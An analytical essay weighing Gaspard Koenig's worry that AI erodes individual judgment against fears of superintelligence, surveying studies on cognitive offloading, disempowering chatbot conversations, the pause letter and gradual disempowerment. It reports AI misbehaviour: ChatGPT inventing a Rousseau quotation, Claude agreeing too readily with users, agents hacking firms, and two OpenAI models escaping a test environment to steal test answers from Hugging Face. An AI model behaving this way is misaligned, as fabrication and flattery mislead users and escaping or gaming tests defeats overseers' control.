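People can hardly judge for themselves if they can't check what they read. Koenig ran into this problem while writing a book about philosophers and the earth. He wanted philosophical remarks about compost, which neither his friends nor Google could find. ChatGPT immediately produced a splendid quotation from the fourth book of Rousseau's *Émile*, but Koenig read the whole volume and found nothing like it. When he pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised, in his view because an apology was the most likely text to follow a complaint. He calls ChatGPT the opposite of Wikipedia, which is obsessive about links.

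In his 2023 column, Koenig conceded that ChatGPT and Bing could give sources on request. But he called these sources probable rather than exact, because no one can retrace how machine learning reaches an answer. When he asked ChatGPT who Gaspard Koenig was, the reply was consistently approximate but not entirely false, which made it hard to denounce.

The complaint is weaker in 2026 because the leading chatbots can search the web and link to the pages they cite. A reader given a linked quotation from Rousseau can open the page and look for the passage. She still can't tell whether the chatbot based its answer on that page, but she can check the quotation without knowing this, just as she can check a historian's footnotes without knowing how he came to his opinion.

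Koenig's point about exact sources remains true, but it matters less than he thought. It matters more whether the linked page supports the answer and whether anybody checks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people check, from a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. In their written answers, 23 described checking the sources the AI cited, and 114 described comparing its output with outside sources. More than half mentioned neither, though some of them may have checked without saying so, and some may have had nothing worth checking.

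### Less effort, or less ability?

Koenig claims that people lose free will by not exercising it. His claim is true only if the loss persists after they stop using AI, because someone may think less about a task while using AI without becoming worse at thinking.

The survey by Lee and colleagues is mostly about effort. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had confidence in themselves. Much of their effort had moved from doing the work to checking it. These are people's own accounts, collected once, so they can't show that AI caused the difference or that anyone's ability had declined. Thinking less critically may even be good judgment when the task is routine, such as writing an ordinary email.

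Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for a more lasting effect. They divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Over three sessions, the chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The effects seen in the chatbot users had not fully disappeared when they wrote alone.

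The study became well known, but it is weak evidence. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their *Comment on* the study that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. The fourth session reused topics that the participants had already written about, so practice may have affected the results. The original paper also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session. Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thought, and people can be expected to remember less of a text they didn't fully write. Participants with a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, so outside help doesn't seem to be harmful in itself.

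The controlled trials are more convincing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Among the 585 people analysed, the AI group solved 71% of these, against 77% in the other group. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly, against 89%, and skipped more of them (8% against 1%). In the fraction experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

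How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start, although they had done about equally well on a pretest.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking again becomes more attractive. This explanation closely resembles the turnstile, but the experiments don't establish it. They lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the researchers don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. The group without AI had also just done 11 problems by themselves, so the others may simply have had less practice.

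Evidence from schools covers longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better while practising mathematics, then 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a tutor that guided students through the work partly avoided the harm. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised questions testing retention. This is the best sign here of lasting harm, though the analysis was observational.

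The evidence is mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI improved people's results while they had it but made no reliable difference once they worked alone. However, people who had been helped by AI rated their unaided performance more highly than the comparison group rated theirs. For Koenig this may be the more worrying finding, since people who overrate their performance have less reason to notice that they are out of practice.

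### Handing over personal decisions

Deciding whom to marry or what to believe is very different from doing fractions, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the decisions Koenig has in mind. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

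In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, a decision where their own judgment plainly matters. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending, and the users came back for the next message.

The researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation, so most of their figures describe what it might do to someone. They also used Claude to rate the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

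Unlike Koenig, Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. They do not count forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS is available, for example. By that standard, Koenig's memorised route protects little beyond his sense of direction. He could answer that people who practise small decisions are better at large ones, which is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

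Koenig's invented quotation is an example of fabrication, one of the less common ways these conversations risked distorting beliefs. Much more often, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and adding links to sources would do little to prevent that.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than average, which fits Koenig's view that people give up their judgment because it is pleasant to do so. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later returned to say they should have listened to their own intuition. They evidently still had their own judgment, though they had not used it when they sent the messages.

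## Does fear of superintelligence distract from the loss of judgment?

People who think the public fears the wrong thing about AI may be claiming that a machine takeover is unlikely, that the loss of individual judgment matters more, or that talk of a takeover draws attention away from that loss. None of these claims follows from the others. Someone could think a takeover likely and still complain that talk of it crowds out other concerns, or think it impossible and see no harm in discussing it.

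Koenig makes the first two claims. In the 2023 column he calls the fear of superintelligence exaggerated and ranks it below another danger, though the danger he puts first there is the collapse of truth. He doesn't make the third claim in the column or in the interview with Napreenko. He blames governments' failure to act on their attachment to productivity gains and their inability to coordinate worldwide. The obstacle he described to Napreenko is enthusiasm for AI, with elites promoting ChatGPT almost recklessly because they fear missing out on profits.

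Koenig wants governments to intervene quickly. He told Napreenko that he dislikes moratoria "for invented reasons", but he objects to the reasons rather than to moratoria themselves. He cites human cloning as a technology that societies have rejected by broad consensus, and he approves of the French ban on mobile phones in middle schools.

### What the pause letter asked for, and who signed it

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023),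 other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

The letter has more in common with Koenig's column than he acknowledges. The first of its four questions is whether machines should be free to flood information channels with propaganda and untruth. The second is about jobs, and the last two are about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The letter also calls for watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, which Koenig fears they will soon be unable to do. A footnote lists cloning, which Koenig also uses as an example, among the technologies that society has already halted.

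Koenig told Napreenko that relatively few of the signatories were AI experts, and that most were astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists. AI researchers were probably a minority, since the institute invited the public to sign and lists 31,810 signatures. But they were prominent among the signatories, and the partial list in e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) begins with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, and Stuart Russell. Koenig names both in his own column, and he had visited Russell for his book. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentions engineers from DeepMind, and Fortune (2023) mentions the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Koenig added that such ideas often come from people who don't truly understand how AI works, but that can hardly be true of these signatories.

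The signatories' motives also differed from the ones Koenig attributed to them. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries included misinformation, a breakdown of trust and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. The sample is small and limited to people willing to reply, but it suggests that some signatories were closer to Koenig's position than to the one he attacked.

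Koenig's remark about experts also looks weaker now. Many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the short statement on extinction in May 2023, as Meyer (2023) notes in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

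The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors. Their number doesn't prove them right, and they have a commercial interest in rules that also bind their competitors. But some people who know how AI systems work clearly share the fear.

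### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Other critics do claim that the fear is a distraction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both. This is a reasonable question, but caring about both is harder if time and money are short. The more distant danger might then get more attention, and one expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* offers a plausible reason. Tegmark's and Bostrom's books tell wonderful stories, the expert says, which makes their subject easy to talk about whether or not it is the greatest risk.

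Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

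Headlines about existential risk raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read. One result suggested distraction: in the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

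This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about anything else. But the effect of five headlines may differ from that of years of news coverage. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name include bias, misinformation and job losses, so their results bear more on Koenig's worry about truth than on his worry about judgment. A survey of the public also can't show how a legislature spends its time or how a foundation allocates its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

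Recent AI incidents have caught legislators' attention. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors cite AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A congressman's response, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), calls for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. But neither document shows that these politicians would otherwise have worked on people's dependence on chatbots. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem with critics' claim that talk of existential risk feeds AI hype and investment, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

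Some campaigners have taken up both concerns. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice in a letter proposing laws against present and future harms, and in 2026 it published a declaration against replacing people in more and more roles.

### Gradual disempowerment

The two fears may also be about the same process. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. The pause letter cited their work, but Reuters quotes Dori-Hacohen as calling it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed, given reports of rising misinformation on Twitter after he bought it (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

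*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the connection much further, arguing that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. In one of its examples, people can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyers have earned money from their own work. The economy serves people mainly because it can't run without them, though consumers sometimes steer it deliberately, for instance through boycotts. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas have always needed people to spread them.

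AI could remove this dependence. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may beat one that waits for a manager's approval, so reluctant firms have to follow. As AI replaces workers, people earn less and their spending has less influence on the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Fixing one problem can worsen another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a wage, for example, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happens, or even to secure basic necessities. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does what its owner asked.

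Koenig could accept much of this. It resembles his turnstile on the scale of a whole society, and his argument that a machine without a body has no goals doesn't count against it. Bostrom's idea of existential risk also covers it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in 2002, 17 years before Koenig's book, Bostrom listed the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values among such risks.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with AI replacing human labour, whereas Koenig told Napreenko that the only jobs to disappear will be those that are already automated. Koenig worries about what happens to a person's judgment, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* a woman could deliberate as carefully as ever and still lose her influence because nobody needs her work, her taxes or her consent, so *arbitre libre* would not protect her. Koenig also trusts societies to decide how they use a technology, while Kulveit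 and colleagues argue that a country which gives up the economic benefits of AI may be overtaken by one that doesn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario is too deterministic. Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that would slow it down, and they imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He counters that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. This is close to Koenig's own view.

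Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They explain how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain but doesn't rule it out.

### What Bostrom has written since

Bostrom also takes up a question close to Koenig's in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, which asks what would be left for people to do if superintelligence arrived and went well. He considers the loss of paid work a shallower problem than the possibility that machines could make even effort outside work unnecessary, so that people might have to find purpose in games, traditions and commitments they choose for themselves. Koenig fears that people will give up choosing while their choices still matter, whereas Bostrom considers a world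 in which most practical choices no longer matter much, however well people make them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) went on to argue for building superintelligence, at least from one point of view. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

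Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. In an invented example, a woman can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, 1,000 if it goes well and none if it goes badly. If she cares only about her expected years, she should accept any risk of catastrophe below 96%. Giving less weight to distant years would lower this figure, but Bostrom finds that even high risks are often worth taking. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

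In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he has left out the case for minimising existential risk. In the discussion of the paper, he says that he would not argue that its stance is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Koenig could object on liberal grounds that a patient consents to her surgery, whereas a few companies would be imposing the risks of superintelligence on everyone without their consent.

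### Which policies would serve both concerns?

A pause on training would do little for individual judgment by itself. The pause proposed in 2023 would have left GPT-4 on the market, and students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues used that model before doing worse in their exam. Conversely, Koenig's main proposal, private ownership of personal data, might restrain services that use people's records to steer them, but it wouldn't stop a lab from training a dangerous system on other data. The program that taught itself Go, for example, used no personal data.

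The two concerns conflict most clearly over competition. Koenig considers competition part of personal freedom. People who fear superintelligence see competition between labs as much of the problem, because no company can safely slow down alone. A pause would also need enforcement. The pause letter proposed that authorities track large pools of computing power, which would be easier with a few big companies than with hundreds of small ones. Koenig defends cash and anonymous payments, so he has reason to be wary of that much supervision.

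A ban on superintelligence alone should trouble Koenig less. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for one that would last until superintelligence has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures. If Koenig is right that superintelligence is a fantasy, banning it would do no harm as long as the law didn't also cover ordinary AI, though he could still dislike the reasoning behind the ban.

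Some measures would help with both superintelligence and the loss of judgment. Watermarks would help people judge what is real and help investigators trace leaked models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Slower development could also help. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said AI might have to advance at a pace that gives society time to "harden", Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also need time to develop resistance to new forms of manipulation.

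Human oversight of AI depends on the overseer's judgment. Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions achieves little if she approves them without checking. The workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. So even someone who worries only about an AI takeover has a reason to want people to stay in the habit of checking.
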